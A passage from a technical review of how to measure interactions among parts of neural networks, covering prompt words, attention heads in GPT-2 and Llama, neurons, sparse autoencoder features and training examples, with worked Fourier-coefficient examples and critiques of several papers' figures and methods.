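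The algorithm replaces the zeros and ones of a mask with continuous weights, which gradually reduce the model's attention to a part. The output then has a Taylor series around the intact prompt. There are n^r coefficients of degree r, too many to compute, so the algorithm instead chooses a random direction in the space of weights and repeatedly differentiates the model's gradient along it. This gives one random estimate per degree for every part at once. Averaging over several directions reduces the error, and the algorithm runs the model directly for the few parts with the most uncertain estimates.

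The guarantee requires stability, which means the Taylor coefficients shrink quickly as the degree grows. Liaw and colleagues checked this on a single prompt with 12 short passages, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They used exact evaluation for the passage containing the answer and applied the algorithm to the other 11. The estimated size of the coefficients decreased over the first four degrees, as stability requires. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and note that removing each of the 12 passages in turn may be faster.

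The algorithm needs the model's gradients, so it would not work on a closed model such as GPT-4o mini. It also estimates only the effects of removing one word at a time, which in the opening example are 0.69 for "never" and 1.06 for "fails". The Taylor series includes mixed terms that describe how pairs of words interact near the intact prompt, but the algorithm does not estimate them.

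## Interactions among attention heads

The formulas for prompt words also apply to components inside the network. Attention heads are a good test case because researchers have already worked out what some of them do, so we can compare measured interactions with known mechanisms.

At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds the result to the vector for the current position. Heads in later layers take the updated vectors as input. Removing one head can therefore change the output of every later head, and some later heads compensate for the missing head.

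### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model gets roughly 80 percent of such sentences right. The circuit has three main steps:

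1. Duplicate token heads detect that one of the names has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here John) stop later heads from attending to the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Among the supporting heads, induction heads do the same job as duplicate token heads through a different mechanism, and negative name movers counteract the name movers. Backup name movers do not normally copy the answer, but they start to when the regular name movers are removed.

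Suppose a network has one main name mover and a slightly less effective backup. The numbers here are invented, and 1 represents the intact network's output.

| Heads kept | Output |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| main only | 1 |
| backup only | 0.8 |
| neither | 0 |

Removing the main head lowers the output by 0.2, and removing the backup has no effect. Removing both lowers it by 1, five times the sum of the separate effects. The Fourier expansion is

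f = 0.7 − 0.3χ_main − 0.2χ_backup − 0.2χ_both

The negative pair coefficient indicates redundancy. The backup head has a sizeable coefficient of its own, even though removing it from the intact network changes nothing.

The spectrum does not show why the heads are redundant. Two heads that always copy the name would give a similar table if one copy were nearly enough for the right answer. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a blog post on interactions, compare this kind of redundancy to a French sentence, which is still recognizably French if any one word is replaced. They treat backup heads as a separate case because these heads behave differently when the main ones are missing. Distinguishing the two cases requires recording the backup head's own output with and without the main head.

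To test for interactions with little compute, the post also suggests removing a group of heads together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. A difference proves that the heads interact, but they may also interact when there is no difference, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

### Ten heads of GPT-2

Aghilar and colleagues measured interactions in this circuit directly. They chose ten heads with five different roles and ran the model with each of the 1,024 subsets removed, replacing each removed head's output with its average over 30 other sentences. The value function was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, averaged over 30 prompts. They repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts.

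For heads i and j, let C be the set of the other heads that remain. The joint difference is the bracket from the two-head example, now computed with C present:

Δ(C) = f(C with i and j) − f(C with i) − f(C with j) + f(C)

Each pair has 2⁸ = 256 such contexts C. Aghilar and colleagues define the pair's synergy as the largest positive value of Δ(C) and its redundancy as the size of the most negative value. Either is 0 if Δ(C) never has the relevant sign. The table gives averages over pairs with the same roles.

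| Roles of the two heads | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction, previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Both name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate token, S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name mover, S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Both S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token, induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

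Much of this agrees with the known circuit. The duplicate token head and the induction head are redundant, as expected if they perform the same function. Both are synergistic with the S-inhibition heads, which use their results in the next step.

Other parts of the analysis are less convincing. In Aghilar and colleagues' table, pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads both have more synergy than redundancy, although they write that the data confirm their prediction that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant. They also report that the most synergistic pair is induction head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) and S-inhibition head 7.3, with a synergy minus redundancy of 0.193. But the four pairs with these roles average 0.380, and the most synergistic pair cannot be below that average, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. For the most redundant pair,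 induction head 5.5 and duplicate token head 3.0, they report −0.226, which matches the table.

The zeros are also surprising, because a synergy of exactly 0 means that Δ(C) was not positive in any of the 256 contexts for any sample of prompts. Aghilar and colleagues mention a detection threshold, which may have removed small values.

### What single-head tests miss

The paper's main finding concerns three heads that contribute little or nothing on their own but raise the output in some contexts. Adding name mover 9.9 to a network without the other nine heads changes the output by −0.052; the change is −0.235 for name mover 10.0 and −0.020 for previous token head 4.11. In their most favourable contexts, these heads raise the output by 0.534, 0.783 and 0.441 respectively. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching, which tests one head at a time, would miss them.

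This is true only if one tests each head with the other nine removed. A name mover cannot pick the right name without the S-inhibition heads, so adding it alone should not help. The heads resemble the inputs to an AND, which have a visible effect only when one removes them from the intact network. Aghilar and colleagues do not report the effects of removing each head from the intact network, although their 1,024 outputs include them. Wang and colleagues had already identified these heads as part of the circuit.

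None of the ten heads is labelled as a backup name mover. An extension to 26 heads includes six backup name movers, but its table of role averages leaves out every pair with a backup head, including pairs of main and backup name movers. Testing all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the 26 heads would take more than two years at the speed of the ten-head experiment, so the results presumably come from a sample. If so, the true extremes could be larger than the measured ones.

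In the extension, synergy exceeded redundancy for 204 of the 325 pairs. The negative name movers show that a negative Δ(C) can reflect interference between heads rather than redundancy. Their synergy minus redundancy with S-inhibition heads averaged about −0.877. Adding negative name mover 10.7 alone raised the output by 1.05, but adding it in its least favourable context lowered the output by 2.02. A likely explanation is that the S-inhibition heads direct it to the right name, which it then suppresses.

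### Averages and extremes

Since 4F({i,j}) is the average of Δ(C) over all contexts, it cannot lie outside the extremes:

−redundancy ≤ 4F({i,j}) ≤ synergy

For the duplicate token and induction heads, F({i,j}) therefore lies between −0.057 and 0. For pairs of name movers, the average coefficient lies between −0.041 and 0.068, so the published values do not determine its sign.

The two measures differ most when opposite interactions cancel in the average. If heads 1 and 2 have Δ = 1 when head 3 is present and Δ = −1 when it is absent, their synergy and redundancy are both 1, but F({1,2}) is 0 and the interaction appears only in the triple coefficient:

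F({1,2,3}) = ⅛ [Δ(head 3 absent) − Δ(head 3 present)] = −1/4

The extremes reveal the interaction, but not that it depends on head 3.

Extremes are also more sensitive to noise. If two heads do not interact but each measured Δ(C) has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the largest of 256 values will be about 2.8σ on average, while their mean will have a standard error of only σ/16. An extreme can also come from a single context in which most of the circuit is missing, which may reveal little about the intact network. Extremes are useful mainly for checking whether two heads ever interact strongly.

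### Heads of Llama

Running the model on every subset is impossible for larger groups of heads, so Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They ran separate experiments on layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32, with 96 heads in each group. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the model's outputs for random masks.

The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The researchers set the outputs of the removed heads to zero and left the other layers intact. For each group, they evaluated 5,000 random subsets, which took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor.

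They then used the fitted function to choose a given number of heads to keep, and tested the pruned model on the other 111 questions. They compared ProxySPEX with the additive method LASSO and with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy at all three sizes in all three groups of layers.

The test set is so small that one question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of about 4 points. The consistent ranking is stronger evidence than any single comparison, though all nine comparisons use the same questions. Choosing the best of 5,000 subsets by their accuracy on 120 questions also favours subsets that scored well on those questions by chance, which puts this baseline at a disadvantage on new questions.

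Pruning does not necessarily require a list of interactions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) avoids the 2ⁿ runs of a complete causal account by learning a single ranking of components. During training, the method repeatedly chooses a random number k and adjusts the ranking so that the network works better with only the top k components intact. Because the method tests components in groups, their interactions affect the ranking, but the ranking does not show which components interact. In the invented example above, the main name mover would rank first and the backup second, but the ranking would not show that the two heads can replace each other.

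### Interactions within and across layers

Butler and colleagues also divided the sum of squared Fourier coefficients among terms with a single head, terms with several heads from one layer, and terms with heads from different layers. They plotted these shares without stating percentages, but they reported that interactions, especially those within a layer, account for a markedly larger share in the deeper groups.

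Of the 4,560 possible pairs of heads in a group, 1,488 (33 percent) are within one layer. A share above 33 percent for within-layer terms would mean that heads in the same layer interact more than the number of pairs alone would suggest.

Part of this may come from the ablation. After setting some heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiply the layer's output by 32 divided by the number of heads kept in that layer. This keeps its typical size roughly constant, but it also makes the contribution of each head depend on how many others remain. Suppose that a layer has only two heads and each adds 1 to the score of the right answer:

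| Heads kept | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | 2 |
| one | 1 | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The heads are additive without rescaling but look completely redundant with it. With 32 heads, rescaling affects each pair less, but there are many pairs. The rescaling is the same in all three groups, so it does not by itself explain why interactions grow with depth, though its effect could vary between layers.

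Using accuracy as the output creates interactions too. Even if two heads make additive contributions to the logits, either one may be enough to put the right answer ahead, which makes accuracy an OR of the two heads. The shares also do not show how much the accuracy varied in total. If removing heads from the last layers hardly changed the accuracy, a large share for interactions there would be a large share of a small variance. Butler and colleagues report no R² for these fits, so it is unclear how well the trees predicted the effects of removing heads.

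The experiment covers one model, one exam subject and nine of the model's 32 layers. It also cannot detect interactions between distant layers, because it removes heads from only one group at a time. In GPT-2's circuit, several important pairs are far apart. Duplicate token head 3.0, for example, is four or more layers before the S-inhibition heads.

### Redrawing a head's output

Later layers may never have received an output of exactly zero from a head during training. Resample ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its output on another prompt. The output can then take many values instead of two, so the parity functions no longer apply directly. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines interactions for this case.

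Take two heads with outputs x and y on the current prompt, and let f(x,y) be the output of the network. The decomposition uses four averages:

- E₁ is the average output when we redraw x and keep y.
- E₂ is the average output when we redraw y and keep x.
- E₁|₂ is the average when we redraw both independently, from two different prompts.
- E₁₂ is the average when we redraw both together, from the same prompt.

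The constant term is E₁₂, the network's ordinary average output. The effect of x is measured with y redrawn, so it equals E₂ − E₁|₂, and the effect of y is E₁ − E₁|₂. The interaction is the part of f(x,y) that these three terms do not explain:

interaction = f(x,y) − E₁₂ − (E₂ − E₁|₂) − (E₁ − E₁|₂)

= f(x,y) − E₁ − E₂ + 2E₁|₂ − E₁₂

The interaction term is zero for any function of the form g(x) + h(y). If f(x,y) = xy, it equals (x − E[X])(y − E[Y]) − Cov(X,Y), the Wick product. MacLeod and colleagues extend this from products to arbitrary functions. For larger groups of parts, they subtract the terms of all smaller groups in the same way.

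If the two parts are independent, E₁|₂ equals E₁₂ and the formula becomes

interaction = f(x,y) − E₁ − E₂ + E₁₂

The Fourier expansion is a special case. Let x and y be independent mask entries that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that

f = F(∅) + F({1})χ₁ + F({2})χ₂ + F({1,2})χ₁₂

Redrawing part 1 makes χ₁ and χ₁₂ average to zero, because each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. This leaves E₁ = F(∅) + F({2})χ₂. Similarly, E₂ = F(∅) + F({1})χ₁ and E₁₂ = F(∅). Substituting these into the formula leaves only F({1,2})χ₁₂. The effects of the single parts are F({1})χ₁ and F({2})χ₂, so each term of the decomposition equals the corresponding Fourier term.

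### The choice of distribution

The same function can have very different interactions under other distributions. Suppose f is the AND of two heads and the distribution keeps each head independently with probability p. When both heads are on, the constant is p², the effect of each head is p(1 − p), and the interaction is (1 − p)².

| p | Constant | Each head | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
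| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The terms add up to 1 in both rows. With p = 0.9, both heads are usually on, so the average accounts for most of the output. If both heads are off, the interaction is 0.81, because the two single-head effects, each −0.81, would otherwise lower the output far below zero.

Dependence between the heads can hide an interaction entirely. If the two heads are always on or off together, with equal probability, then E₁₂ = 1/2 and E₁|₂ = 1/4. The interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 when both are on, and it is also 0 when both are off, because an additive formula reproduces AND exactly on the two masks that occur.

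MacLeod and colleagues also define an average interaction, E₁₂ − E₁|₂, which is 1/4 in this example. It generalises the covariance and is always zero for independent parts, so it cannot replace the pair coefficient in an experiment with independent random masks. In their blog post, they argue that Wang and colleagues estimated something close to this quantity for the inputs of the main and backup name movers, and found it to be large. The match is not exact because Wang and colleagues resampled the inputs of the main heads but knocked out the backup heads.

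They propose monitoring as one application. If a model's components begin to interact on new inputs in ways not seen on carefully checked data, this could be a sign of unsafe behaviour. They report no experiment testing this idea.

### Dividends computed from entropies

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, also computes AND terms for attention heads, under the name Harsanyi dividends. But the value function does not involve the network's answer, and computing it requires no ablation. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra records which positions receive the most attention from each head. The value of a set of heads is minus the joint entropy H of these records. The term for a pair is then

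H(i) + H(j) − H(i,j)

which is the mutual information of the two heads. It measures how much one head's attention reveals about the other's, and it can be high even if neither head affects the answer. For GPT-2 and BERT, an older language model, Bouchaffra computed these terms in the first layer. Setting the outputs of all the heads in that layer to zero would leave every one of the entropies unchanged, although it could change the model's answers completely.

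The pair terms were all positive, as mutual information must be, and every computed triple term was negative. Bouchaffra interprets the negative terms as evidence that groups of three heads are redundant, but they could also result from the small sample. If a head has a different record for each of the 500 problems, its measured entropy is ln 500 ≈ 6.215 nats, the highest value possible with 500 samples. If this is true of three heads, every joint entropy is also ln 500, so each pair term is 6.215 and the triple term is −6.215, even if the heads are unrelated.

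The reported values fit this explanation closely. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer have the value 6.215. In GPT-2's first layer, the pair terms range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and head 1 has a lower entropy than the others. If its entropy is 5.403 and heads 0 and 2 are at the maximum, the triple term for heads 0, 1 and 2 should be −5.403, the value Bouchaffra reports.

Bouchaffra also removed the heads with the lowest scores from GPT-2, which does test their effect on the output. A head's score is its entropy plus half the sum of its pair terms. Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20 percent at random raised it to about 38.0. Random removal was sometimes better when fewer than about 12 percent of the heads were removed. If most heads are near the maximum entropy, a head's pair terms are close to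 its own entropy, so the score mainly ranks heads by how varied their attention is. The results may therefore show that heads with less varied attention are easier to remove, without showing anything about interactions.

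## Interactions among neurons and learned features in hidden layers

A language model has far more neurons than attention heads, and a single neuron often has no clear role. For example, some neurons in image networks respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. One explanation is that a network encodes features across several neurons jointly, much as a computer stores a letter in eight bits. Suppose a feature is present exactly when two neurons are in the same state, and all four combinations of states are equally common. Then neither neuron alone is correlated with the feature. Any subset of neurons could form such a code, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million triples.

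Swingler's *Opening the Black Box*, an early use of Fourier analysis on trained networks, analyzed small fully connected networks as functions of their inputs and did not examine their hidden neurons. Swingler computed the networks' Fourier coefficients, under their older name, Walsh coefficients, and repeated this during training. When the target contained only terms for pairs of inputs, the error fell sharply once the network's pair coefficients became larger than its single-input coefficients. Another network with the same structure got stuck on an approximation made mostly of single-input terms.

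Swingler also estimated the single-pixel coefficients of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using 50,000 random black-and-white images. These coefficients alone reproduced the network's output with a root mean squared error of 0.17. For a network trained on digits with 10 percent of the pixels flipped, the error was 0.32, which Swingler attributes to more interactions. But the error also depends on how much each network's output varies, so R² would be a fairer comparison. Random images look nothing like digits, and random patterns of hidden neuron activity can be just as unlike those in normal use.

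### Spectra over activation patterns

In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) run the network on a dataset, reduce each neuron in one layer to on or off (+1 or −1), and record the output for each resulting pattern. These outputs define the rest of the network as a function f of the pattern, using only patterns that occur on real data. Reducing neurons to two states could lose information, but in all their experiments each pattern came from only one set of activation values.

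The method, ActSpec for short, looks for subsets of neurons with large Fourier coefficients. It builds on the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in 1989 in a paper on cryptography. The algorithm decides about one neuron at a time whether the subset contains it. Each sequence of decisions is a branch, which stands for all subsets consistent with it. If S is the set of neurons included so far and J the set of undecided neurons, the weight of the branch is

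Σ F(S ∪ T)², over all T ⊆ J

If this sum is below a threshold, every squared coefficient in the branch is also below it, so the algorithm discards the branch.

Reing and colleagues test their method on a function of four variables with outputs ±1. One of its coefficients has size 5/8, on {3,4}. Three have size 3/8, on {1,2}, {1,4} and {2,3}, and the other twelve have size 1/8. With a threshold of 9/64 for squared coefficients, the search works as follows:

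1. The branch with variable 1 has weight 24/64 and the branch without it has 40/64, so both survive.
2. Deciding about variable 2 gives three branches with weight 12/64 and one with 28/64, which all survive.
3. Deciding about variable 3 gives eight branches. Four have a weight of only 2/64, so the algorithm discards them.
4. Deciding about variable 4 splits each remaining branch into one large coefficient and one small one, which leaves the four largest.

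The algorithm can estimate a branch's weight without computing its coefficients. It draws one set of random states for the undecided neurons and two independent sets for the decided ones. It evaluates f on the two resulting patterns and multiplies both outputs together with the parity of S in each pattern. The average of this product is the weight of the branch, because all other terms average to zero.

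For outputs of ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so with a threshold of 0.01, at most 100 branches can survive each step. A search over 100 neurons needs at most 20,000 weight estimates, although the neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

### Patterns that never occur

The algorithm assumes that f has a value for every pattern, but the dataset supplies only a tiny share of them. Reing and colleagues set f to 0 for all the others. They illustrate the consequences with five neurons, of whose 32 patterns only four occur. In the table, "on" stands for 1 and "off" for −1:

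| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₅ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | on | 1 |
| on | off | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | on | off | off | on | −1 |
| off | off | on | on | on | 1 |

The output equals X₃, X₄ and X₁X₂ in every row, so {3}, {4} and {1,2} have large coefficients, all 4/32. X₅ and the product X₃X₄ are always 1, so adding X₅, or both X₃ and X₄, to a subset doesn't change its coefficient. As a result, {3,5}, {4,5}, {1,2,5}, {1,2,3,4} and {1,2,3,4,5} also have coefficients of 4/32. The coefficient on {1,2,3,4,5} suggests a five-way interaction, although either X₃ or X₄ alone predicts the output perfectly.

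ActSpec therefore adds a redundancy test. Before adding a neuron to a subset, it checks whether the neuron's state correlates, over the observed patterns, with the parity of any subset of the neurons already included. If so, it rejects the neuron. In the example, X₅ fails because it is constant, and X₃ cannot join {1,2} because it equals X₁X₂. Only {3}, {4} and {1,2} pass. (The paper says that X₃ equals X₁X₂X₄X₅, but this product is 1 in all four rows.)

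The redundancy test also affects how much computation the search needs. With D observed patterns and outputs of ±1, it makes sense to measure a coefficient by the average of f times the parity over those patterns. The squares of these averages sum to 2ⁿ/D instead of 1. In the example, the sum is 32/4 = 8, with each of the eight subsets contributing 1. With 100 neurons and 10,000 patterns, it is about 10²⁶, so the original limit on the number of surviving branches no longer helps.

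Reing and colleagues argue that the algorithm's sampling guarantees carry over. They do for estimating a single coefficient, but the branch weights can be uninformative. If no two observed patterns agree on all the undecided neurons, every branch at that step has the same weight. In the example, half of the eight large coefficients include neuron 1 and half do not. In a wide layer, the search may have to decide about many neurons before the weights differ.

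### What a coefficient over observed patterns means

These coefficients measure correlations in the data, whereas the earlier experiments measured the effects of removing heads. In the five-neuron example, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the network uses neuron 3, neuron 4 or the first two neurons. Switching off neuron 3 alone would answer this, but it would create a pattern that never occurs in the data. Researchers must choose between ablation, which puts the network in unfamiliar states, and correlations, which do not establish the cause.

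Filling in zeros also makes the spectrum depend on which patterns of neuron values occur in the data. If f were 1 in all four rows, the output would not depend on the neurons, but the subsets {5}, {3,4} and {1,2,3} would still have coefficients of 4/32 because their parities are always 1 in those rows. The redundancy test would reject all three, but subsets with weaker correlations between neurons could pass it. Subtracting the average output before filling in the zeros would remove this particular effect.

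The test can also reject a pair of neurons that does encode information jointly. Suppose two neurons agree on 95 percent of inputs, each is on half of the time, and the output is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Together the neurons determine the output, although neither is correlated with it alone. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.9, so ActSpec would probably reject the pair as redundant.

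### Results of ActSpec

For the four-variable function, Reing and colleagues compared ActSpec with methods that give each input one score. Saliency uses the size of the output's gradient with respect to each input, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference input. They measured a variable's true importance by its influence, the sum of the squared coefficients that involve it. The table gives each method's total variation distance from the true scores, where 0 is a perfect match.

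| Method | Hand-built network | Trained network | Constant input added | 96 random inputs added, 1,000 samples | The same, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSpec | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.188 |
| Saliency | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.166 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.389 | 0.377 | 0.467 |
| Shapley values | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.475 | – | – |

This comparison favours ActSpec, which computes influence by definition, while the other methods measure something else. A distance of 0 confirms that the search found the right coefficients, but not that influence is the best measure of importance. ActSpec returned only the four largest coefficients, which alone would give a distance of about 0.03. The distance is 0 if one also assumes that the remaining weight is spread evenly over the other twelve subsets.

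Reing and colleagues treat the other methods' high score for the constant input as an error, because an input that never changes provides no information about the output. But a trained network can use a constant input as a bias term, and changing its value would then change the output. Several of the other methods measure how the output responds to changing an input, while ActSpec measures what information the input's state provides about the output.

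On images of handwritten digits, ActSpec selected different pixels for different tasks. To distinguish 0 from 8, it selected the inner bar of the 8, and to distinguish 1 from 7, the top bar and the width and angle of the 7. With all ten digits, it selected pixels around the general outline of each digit. Integrated gradients and saliency selected roughly the same pixels whether the task involved two digits or all ten.

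Reing and colleagues then varied dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons. In a hidden layer, more dropout led to smaller subsets and to more neurons that were redundant with them. Both results are plausible, since a network trained with dropout cannot rely on many neurons being on together. However, ActSpec rejects redundant neurons, so the extra redundancy alone could have made the subsets smaller.

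The largest test used RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to recognise emotions in sentences. In its tenth layer, ActSpec found sets of up to four neurons. The researchers then set active neurons in these sets to 0 and inactive ones to their average activation in 6,400 sentences. Changing at least one of the sets altered the classification 32.4 percent of the time. This number is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for randomly chosen neurons, and it rises with the number of sets tried.

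Changing single neurons gave a different result from changing the whole set in only 0.96 percent of cases. In one such case, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted emotion of a sentence about a horror podcast, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. This is evidence of an interaction, but the low rate suggests that single neurons were usually enough to predict whether the classification would change.

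### Removing learned features

Neurons may be the wrong parts to study. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of two or three features to this sum, and one learned product combines "coffee" and "star" in contexts about Starbucks. These products describe how features combine in the activations, whereas an ablation spectrum describes the features' joint effect on the output.

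Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured these joint effects in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they varied only the 16 most active features in the activation at one layer and position. They ran the model on 384 random subsets of these features, fitted formulas to 256 of the outputs and tested them on the other 128. The six tasks included subject-verb agreement and the sentences about John and Mary.

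Additive formulas ranked the test subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pair terms raised this to 0.996. Pair terms helped in all 18 combinations of model and task and did better than an equal number of randomly chosen triple terms.

To test whether the additive formula's fit depended on the choice of features, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors with the same sum, spanning the same subspace. The formula fitted worse for these mixtures in all 18 cases. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median share of variance it failed to explain was 2.2 percent with the original features and 12.0 percent with the mixtures. The amount of interaction therefore depends on how one divides an activation into parts, even for the same network and activation.

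Steering, in which researchers add feature directions to change a model's behaviour, produced much stronger interactions. With 16 directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the additive formula failed to explain 64 percent of the variance in the model's performance on exam questions. Adding pair terms reduced this to 39 percent, part of which may be fitting error. Unlike features already present in an activation, directions added from outside do not seem to have nearly additive effects.

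### Three features in a model of cells

With three features, researchers can test all eight combinations and get the exact spectrum. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this for eight triplets in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Each triplet had one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually linked to the same biological process. The outputs were the changes in features at layer 17, measured in standard deviations over 200 cells.

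Removing two features together had, on average, 0.74 times the total effect of removing each one separately. For three features from the same process, the ratio was 0.59. Of 5,000 measured outputs, 4,703 changed by less than the sum of the separate effects and seven changed by more. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the order of the interaction, and that the model has no gates requiring several of these features at once.

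The second conclusion does not follow, because the paper measures damage from removal, and an AND looks redundant by this measure, as the two-head example showed. The next table compares the average ratios with three simple rules, assuming that each feature alone has an effect of 1 except under OR.

| Features removed | AND | Average in Geneformer | Additive | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
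| two | 1 | 1.48 | 2 | 0 |
| three | 1 | 1.77 | 3 | 1 |

The averages lie between AND and the additive rule. Three interchangeable copies of the same information would behave like OR, where removing all three does more damage than the separate removals combined, but that pattern almost never occurred. The results could also come from a chain in which the layer-0 feature activates the later two. Removing it would then already disable them, so removing them as well would add little.

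Pair interactions alone would lower the ratio from 0.74 for two features to 0.48 for three, because the effect of removing all three would be 3 − 3 · 0.52 = 1.44. The actual ratio for three is 0.59, so the three-way interaction is positive and partly offsets the negative pair interactions. In the spectrum of these average values, single features account for 90 percent of the variance, pairs for 9 percent and the triple for less than 1 percent. These shares are only a rough guide, because averages can hide differences between outputs.

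### Reading interactions from weights

Some networks have interactions that one can read directly from their weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study bilinear layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Every output is then a sum of products of two inputs:

Σ b_ij x_i x_j, over all i and j, with b_ij = b_ji

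If we remove inputs by setting them to zero, the AND terms are b_ii x_i² for single inputs and 2b_ij x_i x_j for pairs. All terms involving three or more inputs are zero. We can therefore compute the exact spectrum over masks for any input from the weights, without running any ablations.

In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that activates on words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely to follow. Its largest weights connect features for negation with features that promote negative words. Each of these features has a negligible weight with itself, so the output feature needs both kinds to be active, much like an AND.

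The layer's weights for this output have two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Each corresponds to the square of a weighted sum of inputs, and the difference of two squares can act as a product:

(p + q)² − (p − q)² = 4pq

A feature for negative words (p) contributes equally to both squares, so its contributions cancel unless a negation feature (q) is also present. These two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, although Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand. In larger models, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most features on inputs where the features were active.

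The exact formula holds only within one layer. A second bilinear layer can multiply the results of the first and create interactions among four inputs, and each further layer can double that number. The formula also does not hold for layers with an additional nonlinear function, which most current language models use.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, read Boolean formulas from the weights of ordinary ReLU networks. One network had 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, and learned whether at least one of eight fixed pairs of inputs was fully on. It did not assign one neuron to each pair. For the pair x₃ and x₁₁, six neurons (0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15) had positive weights on both inputs and a negative bias, −b, so each of them computed approximately

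ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a code. Codes overlap; for example, neuron 4 also belongs to the codes of three other pairs. Inputs x₃ and x₄ are not one of the eight pairs, but when both are on, neurons 0 and 4 wrongly signal a match. Neuron 3, which has a negative output weight, cancels this signal. For a correct pair, neuron 3 has weights of opposite sign on the two inputs, so it barely activates.

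A simple procedure recovers the formula from the absolute values of the first-layer weights by matching each input with the one whose values correlate most closely with its own. When the networks had enough training data to learn the function, the procedure almost always identified every pair.

Removing hidden neurons would reveal none of these codes. The network's score before its final sigmoid is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so the effects of removing neurons add. For every input, the spectrum over hidden neurons therefore has no terms above degree 1, even though the network computes eight ANDs. The inputs interact in the step from inputs to hidden neurons, which this spectrum does not cover. Removing inputs would reveal the pairs, but not which neurons compute them or how the codes overlap.

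Adler and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from networks with one hidden layer trained on Boolean formulas. In deeper networks, later neurons can combine the signals of earlier ones, so removing hidden neurons can reveal interactions again if the value function is computed after a nonlinear step that follows those neurons.

*Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) groups the neurons of fine-tuned language models partly by pair scores, defined as minus the bracket for two neurons. With this sign, neurons that back each other up count as synergistic, and neurons that have an effect only together count as redundant. The output is defined as a weighted sum of the results of the neurons' own layer, taken directly after that layer. The neurons' contributions to such a sum add up, so every pair score should be exactly zero. The reported synergy must therefore depend on some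 step that the definition leaves out. Removing the groups reduced performance on new data three to five times as much as removing groups found by clustering, which suggests that the neurons matter, but not that they interact.

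## Interactions among training examples

The parts being ablated can also be training examples. Then f(S) is the output, on one test input, of a network trained only on the examples in S. Each evaluation of f requires training a network, and there may be tens of thousands of examples, so researchers need strong assumptions about the spectrum. The most common is that the examples do not interact.

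### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, approximate f by an additive function, which they call a linear datamodel:

f(m) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θ_i m_i

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They fitted the datamodels as follows:

1. Train a network from scratch on a random half of the training images.
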